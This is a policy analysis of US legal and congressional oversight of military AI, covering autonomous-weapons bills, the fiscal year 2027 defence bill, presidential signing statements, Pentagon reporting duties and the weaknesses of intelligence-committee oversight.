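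The best precedent for Congress is *Little v. Barreme* (1804), which came out of an undeclared naval war with France. Congress had authorized the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports, but President Adams's administration told captains to seize ships sailing from them as well. Captain George Little captured a Danish ship, the Flying Fish, that was leaving a French port, and the Supreme Court held him liable for damages. Chief Justice John Marshall suggested that the president might have had the power to order the seizure if Congress had passed no law on the subject. Because Congress had legislated, the order could not protect Little from liability.

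That is close to a rule about targets, and it bound an officer during a conflict. But the case is limited as a precedent because Adams's administration had stretched the law without claiming a right to defy it, so the Court never had to decide whether such a right existed.

*The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb* (2008), by the law professors David Barron and Martin Lederman, found few presidents before the Korean War who claimed that right. Earlier presidents often acted without asking Congress, but when a statute restricted them, they usually obeyed it or argued that it meant something else. In 1940 Franklin Roosevelt wanted to send Britain old destroyers and new torpedo boats. His attorney general, Robert Jackson, who wrote the three categories 12 years later, found a reading of the law that allowed the destroyers but advised that it barred the torpedo boats, and Roosevelt dropped the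 torpedo boats.

Congress has also banned weapons programmes. In 1985 it cut off tests of an anti-satellite missile against objects in space. From 1993 to 2003 it barred research that could lead to the production of new nuclear weapons with a yield below five kilotons. The president's lawyers can fairly reply that neither law restricted which weapons a commander could fire in battle. A 2015 law comes closer to restricting conduct in war, since it limits interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual and applies during a war.

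Barron and Lederman accept one firm limit on Congress. It cannot put anyone above the president in the chain of command. A law would therefore be unconstitutional if it gave the final say over targets to a Senate committee, or to a general whom the president could not overrule.

Short of that, Congress has the better argument when it writes a general rule in advance. Chase's sentence helps the president less than it seems, because Chase was arguing for more congressional power than the majority in *Milligan* would allow. The president's case gets stronger as a law gets closer to an order about a particular operation. The Supreme Court has never struck down a statute for interfering with a military campaign, so nobody knows how specific a law can be before it becomes unconstitutional. The current Court may favor the president on this question. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), it held that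 Congress cannot make it a crime for the president to use his "conclusive and preclusive" powers, though it did not say which military decisions those include.

### Three possible rules for AI

A ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon would probably survive a constitutional challenge. It would take very little power from the president, who could still launch, or refuse to, for any reason. He would lose only the option of handing the decision to a machine, such as a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. His lawyers could argue that deterrence may need such a system and that the commander in chief should judge whether it does. But Congress has regulated nuclear weapons since 1946, when it put them under civilian custody, and the government can plan for the president's death by naming human successors. The NDAA for fiscal year 2025 already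 made it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, and a ban would turn that policy into a prohibition. It would not stop a president from launching in response to an AI system's false warning of incoming missiles.

Requiring a person to approve each strike is much closer to tactics. A strict rule would disable defences that the Navy has used for decades, such as the Phalanx gun, which can detect and shoot at incoming missiles on its own. Few judges would want to uphold such a rule if a ship were sinking. Congress could exempt the defence of ships and bases, which would remove the president's best example against the rule.

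The claim that approval takes too long is weaker than it sounds for planned strikes. At the Pentagon's figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours in Iran, 21 officers on duty around the clock could have reviewed every target, with one officer spending a full hour on each. Real reviews also need lawyers and intelligence analysts, but the American military is large enough to provide them. But if a rule requires only approval, with no minimum time or information, an officer can comply by clicking a button. Just Security recounted reports that Israeli operators often treated the recommendations of Lavender, an AI targeting system, as though a human had already made the decision.

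A testing standard is the easiest of the three rules for Congress to defend, because it applies before combat and resembles existing laws. Since the 1980s the Pentagon has had to complete realistic tests of a major weapon before full production, unless a senior official grants a waiver. The serious objection is that companies update AI models every few months, and if every update needs months of testing, soldiers will be using old software against enemies with newer software. A waiver for urgent need would help, although officials could come to use it routinely.

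### What the 2026 Senate bills would require

Senators introduced a cluster of military AI bills in May and June 2026, before the Armed Services Committee drafted its NDAA. Just Security compared them:

- Chris Coons and Jack Reed's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act covers how the Pentagon buys, tests and uses autonomous weapons with AI. It sorts AI capabilities by how much human judgment they need to reduce risks to life. It requires testing throughout a system's life but does not necessarily specify benchmarks.
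- Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act requires a clear chain of command for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Operators must be able to shut a system down and must assess whether its outputs comply with US and international law. Tests must include a realistic presence of civilians.
- Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act prohibits certain military uses of AI. It also requires proof that AI systems involved in the use of force make no more errors than trained human operators.
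- Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act requires senior approval and notice to Congress before the Pentagon deploys the riskiest kinds of AI.
- Mark Kelly's Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act concentrates on design, testing and training that help a commander understand what a weapon is doing. He also wrote a separate bill with Tom Cotton, a Republican, on whether service members lose skills as they come to rely on AI.

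Slotkin's error-rate test would be hard to apply, although it sounds like the most precise of these requirements. Someone would have to measure how often trained officers pick the wrong target, including mistakes that an investigation might not find for months. A system could also pass on its average error rate because it beats human analysts over open desert, even if it does worse than they do in a crowded city.

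Gillibrand's bill covers the most software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) lists uses that the secretary of defense must designate as "high-consequence", including target recommendation for lethal operations, cyber operations likely to have effects outside the department's own systems, and autonomous weapons. An under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior must determine in writing that the Pentagon has tested the application, reviewed its legality, recorded its known failure modes and arranged to keep logs and monitor it after deployment.

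The secretary must then notify the two Armed Services Committees at least 15 days before the first deployment of a category of application. In extraordinary circumstances he can notify them up to 48 hours afterwards if he explains why. The committees get no vote (a later section takes up bills that would require one). The word "category" also leaves a large gap, because once the Pentagon has given notice of AI for target recommendation, it could argue that replacing the model with a much more capable one needs no new notice. Since the bill binds only the Department of Defense, it would cover the NSA but not the CIA.

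None of the bills fully defines meaningful human control. Kelly's comes closest, according to Just Security, because it describes what commanders must understand about a weapon and its surroundings. The bills do not specify how much time and information an operator needs before approval counts as a real check.

### The Senate committee's version

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June and included a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association reported that the framework largely follows the Coons–Reed bill and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. The committee's Republican majority accepted the framework into the base text, which is some evidence that limits of this kind can win votes in both parties. In the same text, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

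The committee tried to specify what Directive 3000.09 means by "appropriate levels of human judgment." People must be able to supervise a system, intervene and end its operation. The system must supply enough data for them to monitor it, include a fail-safe for manual control, and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. Those records could matter more than the general wording, because an investigator can use them to check whether the officer or the software made a mistake.

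The draft would also put the directive's review process into law, so the secretary, who can now change or drop that process himself, would need Congress to amend the statute. The draft bans AI from any decision to start the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon but omits Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. It does not appear to include the rule most open to a commander-in-chief objection, a requirement that a person approve each strike.

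The draft's testing provisions depend on the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, who would have to check that systems work against an adaptive enemy. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft also sets up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

### Section 1524 and the White House's objections

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence bill on 4 June by 44 votes to 12. It contains a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for getting new AI models onto Pentagon networks faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The full House passed the bill in July by 216 votes to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. Incident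 reporting is more likely than most provisions to survive negotiations between the chambers, because both chambers' bills provide for it.

Section 1524 of the House bill would control how the Pentagon rewrites Directive 3000.09. The White House opposed the section on 21 July in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026). It called the language imprecise and objected to having to measure qualities such as the degree of "human involvement". It made the same complaint about metrics and other constraints for AI decision-support systems. It said the resulting process would be overly bureaucratic, slow down new capabilities and so lead to American deaths.

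The complaint about metrics is partly right. A Pentagon office could measure how long an officer spends on each target, and officers could then wait out the time while thinking about something else. But some crude numbers would still be useful. If officers in one unit reject 1 in 10 of the software's suggestions and those in another reject 1 in 5,000, Congress would want to know why.

The White House made no constitutional objection to section 1524, although it raised such objections to other sections in the same document. It "strongly" objected to section 903, which would require the Pentagon to send Congress plans and analysis 60 days before acting on a geographic combatant command, such as CENTCOM. It said that section infringes on the president's role as commander in chief. It cited the same role in objecting to section 2828's limits on naming military bases, and said that sections 1116,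 1117 and 1121, on firing and hiring civilian workers, could impede the president's control of the executive branch.

| Section of the House bill | What it concerns | The White House's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1524 | policy on autonomous weapons and AI decision support | imprecise and bureaucratic |
| 903 | 60 days' notice before changes to regional commands | infringes on the commander-in-chief role |
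| 2828 | names of military bases | constrains the commander in chief |
| 1116, 1117, 1121 | cuts and hiring freezes in the civilian workforce | could impede control of the executive branch |

The administration defended its power to name bases on constitutional grounds but did not do the same for its power to set AI policy. This suggests that its lawyers did not think section 1524 touched a preclusive power, or did not think the point worth making yet. The president can still raise the objection in a signing statement if the section becomes law. The White House may also view the Senate's nuclear ban differently, because it was commenting on the House bill, and section 1524 concerns the content of a policy and does not ban any weapon.

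The objection to section 903 matters more for future AI laws. The White House argued that having to submit plans 60 days ahead would stop the president from moving forces quickly. It could make much the same argument against Gillibrand's 15-day requirement, particularly if the AI system were needed in a war already under way, but her 48-hour exception addresses most of that objection.

### Whether the NDAA and the new directive will arrive

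None of these provisions was law in early December 2026. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) noted that Congress and the Pentagon had disagreed publicly in the year before the House vote. The Democrats then won both chambers in the November election. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's prospects as uncertain. The hardest dispute was over the size of the defence budget, followed closely by the Iran war. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that some lawmakers feared the NDAA would fail for the first time in decades. AI was not among the disputes reported to be delaying the bill.

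The outlook improved a little on 3 December, when the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards combining the NDAA with a bill to keep the government open after 11 December (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Thune said that the NDAA was far enough along to pass if it were attached to another bill, and that text could appear that weekend. It was still unclear whether Trump and House Republicans would accept the limits on operations against Iran that Democrats wanted in the package.

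If the NDAA does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, both versions expire and drafting starts again. Democrats would then control the committees and could write stricter AI rules, but they would still need Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override his veto.

The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without waiting for Congress, and Trump told it to do so in his June memorandum. No revised version appears to have become public by early December. Tan argued in July that the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons need an update more than an overhaul. The secretary could change the directive much more than that, and current law would only require him to notify the defence committees.

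### The plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth's proposed drone headquarters tests how much the executive can build while Congress is still deciding. The Pentagon wants to send Trump a nominee for its first permanent commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October, according to the 30 November memo that Vincent obtained. The memo gave officials until 4 December to tell the services to create career fields in robotics, and until 31 December to confer with Congress on special purchasing and personnel powers.

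Section 917 of the Senate committee's NDAA would authorize a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields and power to run operational tests. The National Law Review noted that this command would largely match Hegseth's design but have less authority over purchasing. The House bill has no equivalent. In December the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee signalled doubts about the effort, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for it in the NDAA as shaky.

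Funding is also uncertain. According to Legal 500, the administration put $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance initiative in the part of the budget it hoped to pass with only Republican votes. By December, Jewish Insider described the bill containing that part as unlikely to advance.

The commander's nomination is due four days after Democrats take control of the Senate. They could reject the nominee, or delay the vote and demand rules on human judgment or testing in exchange for holding it. That would pressure Hegseth but wouldn't stop the work, because the Pentagon's office for uncrewed systems is already coordinating investment in drones and the services will still do most of the buying.

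## Signing statements and laws that require reports

Most of the limits on AI that Congress has put into defence law so far are reporting requirements. The Pentagon must tell certain committees what it has approved, changed or waived. Presidents rarely veto a whole defence bill over a reporting requirement they dislike, but they can sign the bill and announce that they will comply with the requirement only as far as they think the Constitution requires.

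### What a signing statement does

A signing statement is a document that the president issues when he signs a bill into law. Halstead (2007) explained in *Presidential Signing Statements* that presidents use them to comment on the law, interpret its wording or object to parts of it on constitutional grounds. Presidents also use them to announce that officials will apply the law in line with the president's view of his own powers. Many are harmless, such as one in which President Clinton praised a spending act for moving the country towards a balanced budget.

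A veto rejects the whole bill, though Congress can override it. An executive order gives instructions to officials and need not concern a new law. It can have legal force if it rests on a power the president already has. The White House's July 2026 objections to the House defence bill were a statement on a pending bill, which comes while Congress can still change the text, whereas a signing statement comes when the text is final.

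A signing statement doesn't change the text of the law, and judges pay it little attention. GAO's *Presidential Signing Statements Accompanying the Fiscal Year 2006 Appropriations Acts* (2007) found fewer than 140 federal cases since 1945 that cited one, mostly as background on a law's purpose. The practical effect of a signing statement is inside the executive branch. A Pentagon lawyer who decides how much to put in a report to Congress works for the president, and can learn from the statement which duties the president wants to read narrowly. If the lawyer leaves out something the statute requires, the Pentagon may have broken the law, but an incomplete report seldom leads to a court case.

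### The dispute over the practice

The case for signing statements starts from the president's duty to the Constitution, which overrides any statute that conflicts with it. Walter Dellinger, who headed the Office of Legal Counsel under Clinton, advised in 1994 that the president should presume laws to be valid, and should carry out even a provision he doubts if the Supreme Court would probably uphold it. He thought the president could refuse to carry out a provision if he concluded that it was unconstitutional and that the Court would probably agree. Dellinger cited *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which President Wilson had fired a postmaster without the Senate consent that a statute required. The Court struck down the statute, and no justice faulted Wilson for disobeying it.

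Signing statements can also be defended on practical grounds. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, call the yearly defence act one of the few "must-pass" bills in Congress. Vetoing the whole act over one constitutionally doubtful reporting requirement would be disproportionate, and a president who announces his objection at least warns Congress.

An American Bar Association task force argued in 2006 that the Constitution lets the president sign a bill or veto it, and that if he thinks part of a bill is unconstitutional, he should veto it rather than sign it and ignore that part. Ignoring one section of a signed bill has much the same effect as a line-item veto, which would let him cancel single items. The Supreme Court struck down a line-item veto in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), even though Congress had granted the president that power.

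Congress also loses its chance to override the president, because it can vote to override a veto but not a signing statement. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 passed the House by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). Both majorities exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so if President Trump had vetoed the act over its reporting duties and nobody had changed their vote, it would have become law anyway, as the fiscal year 2021 act did over his veto.

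Dellinger's reasoning can justify refusing to carry out a particular provision, but it gives less support to the vague objections that presidents usually write. His test requires the president to judge whether a specific provision is constitutional and predict whether the Court would agree. A promise to treat a section "consistent with" the president's authority does neither, and could mean full compliance or none. Government Executive's *Presidential signing statement on Defense bill raises red flags* (2008) reported the same worry at a hearing on President George W. Bush's objections to that year's defence act. Banning signing statements would not solve the problem, since a president could still ignore a provision without saying so.

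### Trump's statement of 18 December 2025

On 18 December 2025, Trump signed the fiscal year 2026 act, which also contains the yearly law for the intelligence agencies. His *Statement by the President* lists nearly 60 sections as raising constitutional concerns, some of them more than once.

| Objection | Sections named | Example | How the administration will apply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| They require information he may keep from Congress | 25 | 6521, notice of FBI counterintelligence investigations of candidates and officeholders | It may withhold what could harm national security, foreign relations, internal deliberations or his duties |
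| They require a report, notice or certification before he acts | 5 | 1507, cyber testing teams | Only where doing so first is "feasible" and fits his powers |
| They limit his control of personnel and materiel | 2 | 915(a) and 1046(a) | Consistent with his authority as commander in chief |
| They hold back funds until the Pentagon acts | 2 | 1635, staffing of a nuclear policy office | Consistent with his "exclusive" authority as commander in chief |
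| They require access to secrets | 2 | 6504, CIA chaplains | Consistent with his control of secret information |
| They dictate US positions in military and foreign affairs | 9 | 1266 | Consistent with his military and foreign affairs powers |
| They require officials to propose laws | 19 | 652 | At his discretion |

The claim about information has a legal basis. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court recognized that presidents can keep some communications confidential, though not in every case. But a president normally claims that privilege over particular documents after someone requests them. Trump reserved it in advance over 25 duties and gave a single sentence of reasons for all of them.

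Six of the 25 are in the intelligence part of the act. Going by the section headings in the U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), they cover the secret schedule of intelligence spending, how closing diplomatic posts affects intelligence work, security at CIA sites, the FBI investigations in the table, FBI case data, and policy towards certain foreign agents. None of the six is specifically about AI.

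Section 1622 could matter more for AI, and Trump objected to it twice. He described it as requiring sensitive information about programmes and operations that fail or are compromised. It appears to have created a new duty to notify Congress about "sensitive activities", which Counsel Stack's *United States Code · Title 10* defines as Pentagon activities that could do lasting harm if compromised. If an autonomous cyber tool spread into the wrong country's networks, Congress might first hear of it through such a notice.

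Trump's reservation about prior notice leaves the executive to decide when notice is feasible. This is sensible for some decisions, such as withdrawals below a minimum number of troops, which were among Trump's examples. A president may have to move troops out of danger before anyone can write a certification. The reservation is harder to justify for section 1507. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), that section stops the secretary of defense from eliminating certain cyber assessment teams, or red teams, without first giving Congress a certification. These teams support the testing of Pentagon programmes by attacking their own side's systems to find weaknesses. It is hard to think of an emergency in which the Pentagon would have to close one before it could write to Congress.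 Trump also listed section 1546, in the same cyberspace title, in his reservations about both prior notice and information.

The president's objection on personnel and materiel has the widest implications for future AI laws. He claimed authority over what he believes "necessary or advisable" for military missions, and a president could easily apply that claim to software. If Congress banned the use of a frontier model to select targets, the president's lawyers could reuse the objection almost unchanged, but they would still have to show that the choice of model was a preclusive power, meaning one that Congress cannot restrict.

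### The AI provisions that drew no listed objection

None of the act's main AI provisions is among the sections Trump named. These provisions include a security policy for the Pentagon's AI systems (section 1512), a team to assess AI models (1533), a committee on advanced AI (1535), notice of waivers for autonomous weapons (1061), and four sections on AI and the intelligence agencies (6601–6604).

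Trump also did not object to Section 1532, although it bans the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and from certain other foreign sources. The secretary may waive the ban for purposes such as research or counterterrorism. Laws generally do not govern which models the military may use, and this section is a small exception. Trump had little reason to resist a ban on Chinese software, so his silence does not show how he would treat a ban on an American model he wanted.

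The list omits the AI sections, but this is only weak evidence that he accepts them, because most of his lists begin with "including", which leaves room to add sections later. No single legal principle easily explains his choices either. He objected to section 1635, which according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation grew out of a Senate proposal to withhold half the funds of several offices until the Pentagon restructured another office. He did not name section 1509, which limits funds for the Pentagon's project to link its command networks until the secretary provides a framework for it.

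### What the Pentagon must already report about AI

Congress added to the duties on autonomous weapons year by year, according to Basumallik and her colleagues.

| Law | What the defense committees receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024 act | A briefing on any change to Directive 3000.09, with the reasons | Within 30 days of the change |
| Fiscal year 2025 act | A report on approved and deployed lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received waivers | Yearly until the end of 2029 |
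| Section 1061 (2026 act) | Written notice of each waiver under the directive | Within 30 days of the waiver |
| Section 1513 (2026 act) | An update on security rules for AI contractors | 16 June 2026 |
| Section 1534 (2026 act) | A briefing on isolated environments for trying out AI | 1 August 2026 |
| Section 1535 (2026 act) | A report on preparing for advanced AI | 31 January 2027 |
| Section 1533 (2026 act) | Briefings on a framework for assessing AI models | Within 30 days of major milestones; framework due June 2027 |

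Congress could learn the most from Section 1533 about decision-support software, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover. But the Pentagon has until January 2028 to finish assessing its major AI systems, and a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. As Basumallik and colleagues note, some of the most powerful systems might have far fewer users. A targeting tool used by 40 officers in one headquarters could fall below the threshold.

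Some of these duties are also hard for outsiders to check. The Pentagon had to set up the committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026, but as of 30 June no public document showed whether it had done so. The law did not require the Pentagon to disclose this. Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth in March asking for a staff briefing on the plans.

The duty to report changes to Directive 3000.09 became more important when Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days of 5 June, or by 3 September. If the Pentagon has issued a new version without publishing it, the defense committees should still have had a briefing within 30 days. Section 1061's duty to report waivers applies to any successor directive, but the Pentagon would have no waivers to report if the new version dropped the requirement for senior review.

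### GAO's check on 19 provisions

GAO carried out its 2007 review for Senator Robert Byrd and Representative John Conyers, who wanted to know what agencies did with provisions the president had objected to. Its lawyers found that Bush had objected to 160 provisions in his signing statements on the spending acts for fiscal year 2006. They chose 19 of these, including at least one from each act and covering 11 of the 12 kinds of objection they had identified. They then asked the responsible agencies what they had done about each one.

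Of the 16 provisions that applied, agencies had carried out 10 as written and failed to do so for 6. The other 3 applied only after events that had not happened, such as the use of certain emergency funds.

Two of the six failures were at the Pentagon. It left Iraq out of the separate budget documents that Congress had demanded on the cost of military operations, and it took 38 days instead of the required 21 to answer a House subcommittee chairman. In another, the border agency was required to move its checkpoints near Tucson every seven days, but it closed them for short periods instead and called the law "advisory".

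GAO said that it could not conclude that the signing statements had caused the failures. It did not check how often agencies fail to follow similar provisions that no president has objected to, so its study cannot show whether six failures in 16 is unusual. Federal agencies often miss deadlines even when the president has not objected to them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) said it had not sent Congress a housing plan because it did not normally produce such plans. Two other agencies had notified committees of spending decisions without getting the approval that the acts required, but they had a good argument under *INS v. Chadha* that requiring committee approval was unconstitutional.

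In a second review of ten more provisions, GAO found that agencies had not yet implemented three. It again declined to attribute this to the signing statements. To show cause, a study would need to compare provisions the president objected to with similar ones he accepted, and to examine the instructions that officials received. The results for the 19 provisions also cannot be generalized to all 160, because GAO did not select them at random.

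### The Bergdahl exchange

A later case links a president's objection more directly to the breaking of a rule. A section of the defence act for fiscal year 2014 required the secretary of defense to notify Congress at least 30 days before transferring a detainee out of Guantánamo Bay. When President Obama signed the act in December 2013, he wrote that the section could violate the separation of powers in some circumstances, because the executive needed to act swiftly in negotiations over detainees.

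On 31 May 2014 the Obama administration sent five Taliban detainees to Qatar in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, whom the Taliban had held since 2009. It had not given Congress the required 30 days' notice. Officials argued that delay would have endangered Bergdahl's life and that Congress could not have meant the rule to apply in such a case.

That August, GAO concluded that the Pentagon had broken the law. A separate spending act barred the use of the act's funds for transfers that did not follow the notice rule, and the Pentagon had spent nearly $1 million on this one. GAO did not decide whether the notice rule was constitutional as applied to the exchange. Its finding could not undo the transfer, and no official faced charges.

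Obama might have made the exchange without a signing statement, so the case doesn't prove that the statement caused the breach. But his objection came five months before the breach, which shows that such objections can be accurate warnings. Congress found out about the breach at once because the return of a captured soldier was world news. If the Pentagon fails to report a decision about a secret AI system, there may be no public event to reveal it.

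### A waiver for an autonomous drone swarm

Suppose that on 1 March the deputy secretary of defense waives the senior review for a swarm of small attack drones that the Navy wants to use in an ongoing war. Under the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (AGORA), the secretary must notify the Armed Services and Appropriations committees in writing by 31 March. The notice must be unclassified but can include a classified annex.

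Trump did not name section 1061, so the last column below shows what could happen if his administration extended the December reservations to it.

| | The section as written | With the December reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the waiver | Why the Navy cannot wait for the usual review | "Urgent military need", without the plans or internal advice behind it |
| Description of the weapon | What the swarm is and does, with secret details in the annex | A general description, with some details missing even from the annex |
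| Expected duration | Six months, for example | Probably the same, unless the date would reveal a military plan |
| Date of the notice | By 31 March | By 31 March, since the reservation on "feasible" notice covers only notice before an action |

The classified annex already protects military secrets from the public. Applying the reservation on information would keep those secrets from the committees too, making it much harder for members to judge whether the need was urgent.

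Even full compliance would give Congress limited information. The drones could have been in combat for four weeks before the notice arrived. If they attacked the wrong trucks on 10 March, the secretary would not have to report it. He would also not have to include test results or the limits on where the Navy may use the swarm. If the Navy kept using the drones under the waiver after the six months, section 1061 would not require another notice. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress require an update whenever a waiver runs past its expected end.

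The yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons would fill some of these gaps. It covers systems that received waivers, and the 2026 act added legal reviews to what it must cover, so the committees should learn whether lawyers had examined the swarm. But the report could arrive months later, and the administration could withhold parts of it on the same grounds.

A missing notice would be harder for the committees to detect than a vague one. If they hear nothing all year, the Pentagon may have waived no reviews, or it may have waived some without telling them. Congress could reduce that uncertainty by requiring the Pentagon to report the number of waivers every three months, even when it is zero. If the Pentagon reported a false number, an inspector general would at least have a specific statement to investigate.

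If the notice does arrive and the committees dislike its contents, they can question the deputy secretary in a closed hearing or try to restrict the drones in the next defence act. The president could sign that act too, but object that the restriction interferes with his control of materiel.

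## Why congressional oversight of intelligence agencies is weak

A report to Congress is useful only if somebody there can tell whether it is accurate and complete. The Senate and House intelligence committees are mainly responsible for checking what the intelligence agencies report. They have a broad legal right to information but few ways to check what the agencies give them. AI makes some of that checking harder, although AI systems could also leave better records of their decisions than people do.

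### What the committees have a right to know

Congress created the Senate and House intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, after investigations led by Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike exposed years of abuses. The National Security Act requires the president to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities, including significant ones still being planned. The director of national intelligence and the agency heads have a similar duty, and must also report significant failures and hand over material that either committee requests.

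The Act requires agency heads to inform the committees with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. This qualification leaves agencies room to delay or to brief in general terms, even though the Act bars them from withholding information on the grounds that giving it to the committees would itself be an unauthorized disclosure.

The committees cannot veto an operation, but they do have some influence. DeVine (2019), in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, quoted a former CIA inspector general, Britt Snider, on why an administration would hesitate to go ahead over the committees' doubts. If the operation lasts more than a year it will need more money from Congress, and if it ends in disaster the president will want Congress to have been on board. (Covert action also requires a written finding by the president, under rules that a later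 section covers.)

Congress authorizes intelligence spending through a yearly intelligence authorization act. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) gives the administration's total request for the National Intelligence Program, $81.9 billion, but almost nothing about how the agencies would divide it. Those details are in a classified schedule that has the force of law. The committee's rules allow any senator to read the schedule, but the public cannot.

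Most of the intelligence committees' hearings are closed, so outside experts cannot hear officials' answers and dispute them. Inspectors general partly make up for this, since they can interview employees and read files. Employees can also complain to Congress about a secret programme through an inspector general.

### Patrols and alarms

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), compared two ways Congress can supervise an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of the agency's work for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, it waits for outsiders to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer fire alarms. If an agency wrongly denies veterans a benefit, the veterans will complain to their representatives, who can then spend their time on a real problem and take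 credit for fixing it.

Secrecy keeps most people from alerting Congress to an intelligence agency's mistakes. Suppose an agency's software wrongly links a shopkeeper in Karachi to a militant group. He doesn't know the software exists, and he has no representative in Congress. The analysts and contractors who know about the mistake could go to prison for telling a reporter. Congress can still learn of mistakes through leaks, complaints made through an inspector general, and failures too large to hide.

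The committees therefore have to rely more on patrols, which take more time and staff, but in practice they still tend to wait for problems to surface. In a March 2026 lecture, the law professor Ashley Deeks described oversight by Congress and the courts as reactive (summarised in Handrinos 2026, *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*).

### Reliance on the agencies for facts

The committees get most of their information about an agency from the agency itself, and may have no other source when officials do not answer. A law for fiscal year 2025 required the director of national intelligence and the secretary of defense to set up a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine, a relatively uncontroversial subject. A year later, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for fiscal year 2026 reported that the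 group did not exist and that the agencies had been "unresponsive to repeated congressional inquiries". The committees responded by giving the agencies another 30 days.

Even the budget, the committees' strongest tool, depends on the agencies' bookkeeping. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported that the House committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 describes a "significant" amount of intelligence funding as missing from the documents that justify the budget to Congress. The law has required audited yearly accounts since 2014, but according to the bill, only one part of the 18-agency intelligence community has achieved a clean audit. If a committee cannot trace the money, it will struggle to find an AI project that an agency has not mentioned.

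Political pressure can also slant the information before it reaches Congress. Representative Jim Himes, the Democrat who will chair the House committee from January 2027, said that analysts now hesitate to write on controversial topics, according to The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump's handling of US spy agencies*. He has a partisan interest in saying so, but he also cited an official, legally required survey of the intelligence workforce in which, he said, employees had begun to report political pressure in 2025.

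### Few staff and little reward for members

Each committee has a few dozen staff members. If 50 staff members divided the $81.9 billion request equally, each would be responsible for more than $1.6 billion of spending a year. Because the committees cannot send classified documents to universities or trade associations for comment, they cannot make up for the shortage of staff with outside help, as a committee on farming or banking could.

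Members have little electoral reason to ask for more staff. In *The Domestic Politics of Irrational Intelligence Oversight* (2011) and related work, the political scientist Amy Zegart counted the interest groups active in different policy fields and found very few concerned with intelligence. She also found that long service was much rarer on the intelligence committees than on the Armed Services Committees. A senator who spends ten years working on military bases can show voters the jobs, but may be unable to tell them about ten years of work on satellite programmes. Zegart's counts predate most of the lobbying over AI, so there may be more interest groups concerned with intelligence today.

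Congress made the shortage of experience worse with its own rules. The House limits how long most members can serve on its intelligence committee. DeVine explained that the limit was meant to stop members from growing too close to the agencies but may also prevent them from building deep expertise. The Senate abolished its limit in 2004.

In a passage that DeVine quoted, the 9/11 Commission said that members of Congress were drawn to personal investigations and possible scandals at the expense of routine review, and that "the unglamorous but essential work of oversight has been neglected". Party loyalty can also weaken the incentive to investigate. The Straits Times reported that the Republican-run Congress gave the agencies little scrutiny in the first two years of Trump's second term, while the administration fired or forced out hundreds of officers.

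For AI, the obstacle to oversight may be agreement between the parties rather than conflict. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, says she argues that members may have little interest in restraining military and intelligence AI because both parties see it as key to competing with China. The AI provisions that both parties have supported in 2026 suggest that this consensus still leaves room for reporting requirements.

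### Divided jurisdiction

DeVine noted that ten other committees share responsibility for some part of intelligence: the armed services, foreign affairs, homeland security, judiciary and appropriations committees of both chambers. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission called the arrangement "dysfunctional" and recommended either a joint committee or a single committee in each chamber that would both authorize intelligence programmes and appropriate the money. Congress adopted neither. Zegart found that separating authorization from appropriation weakened the intelligence committees, because an agency that loses an argument with them can try again with the appropriations committees.

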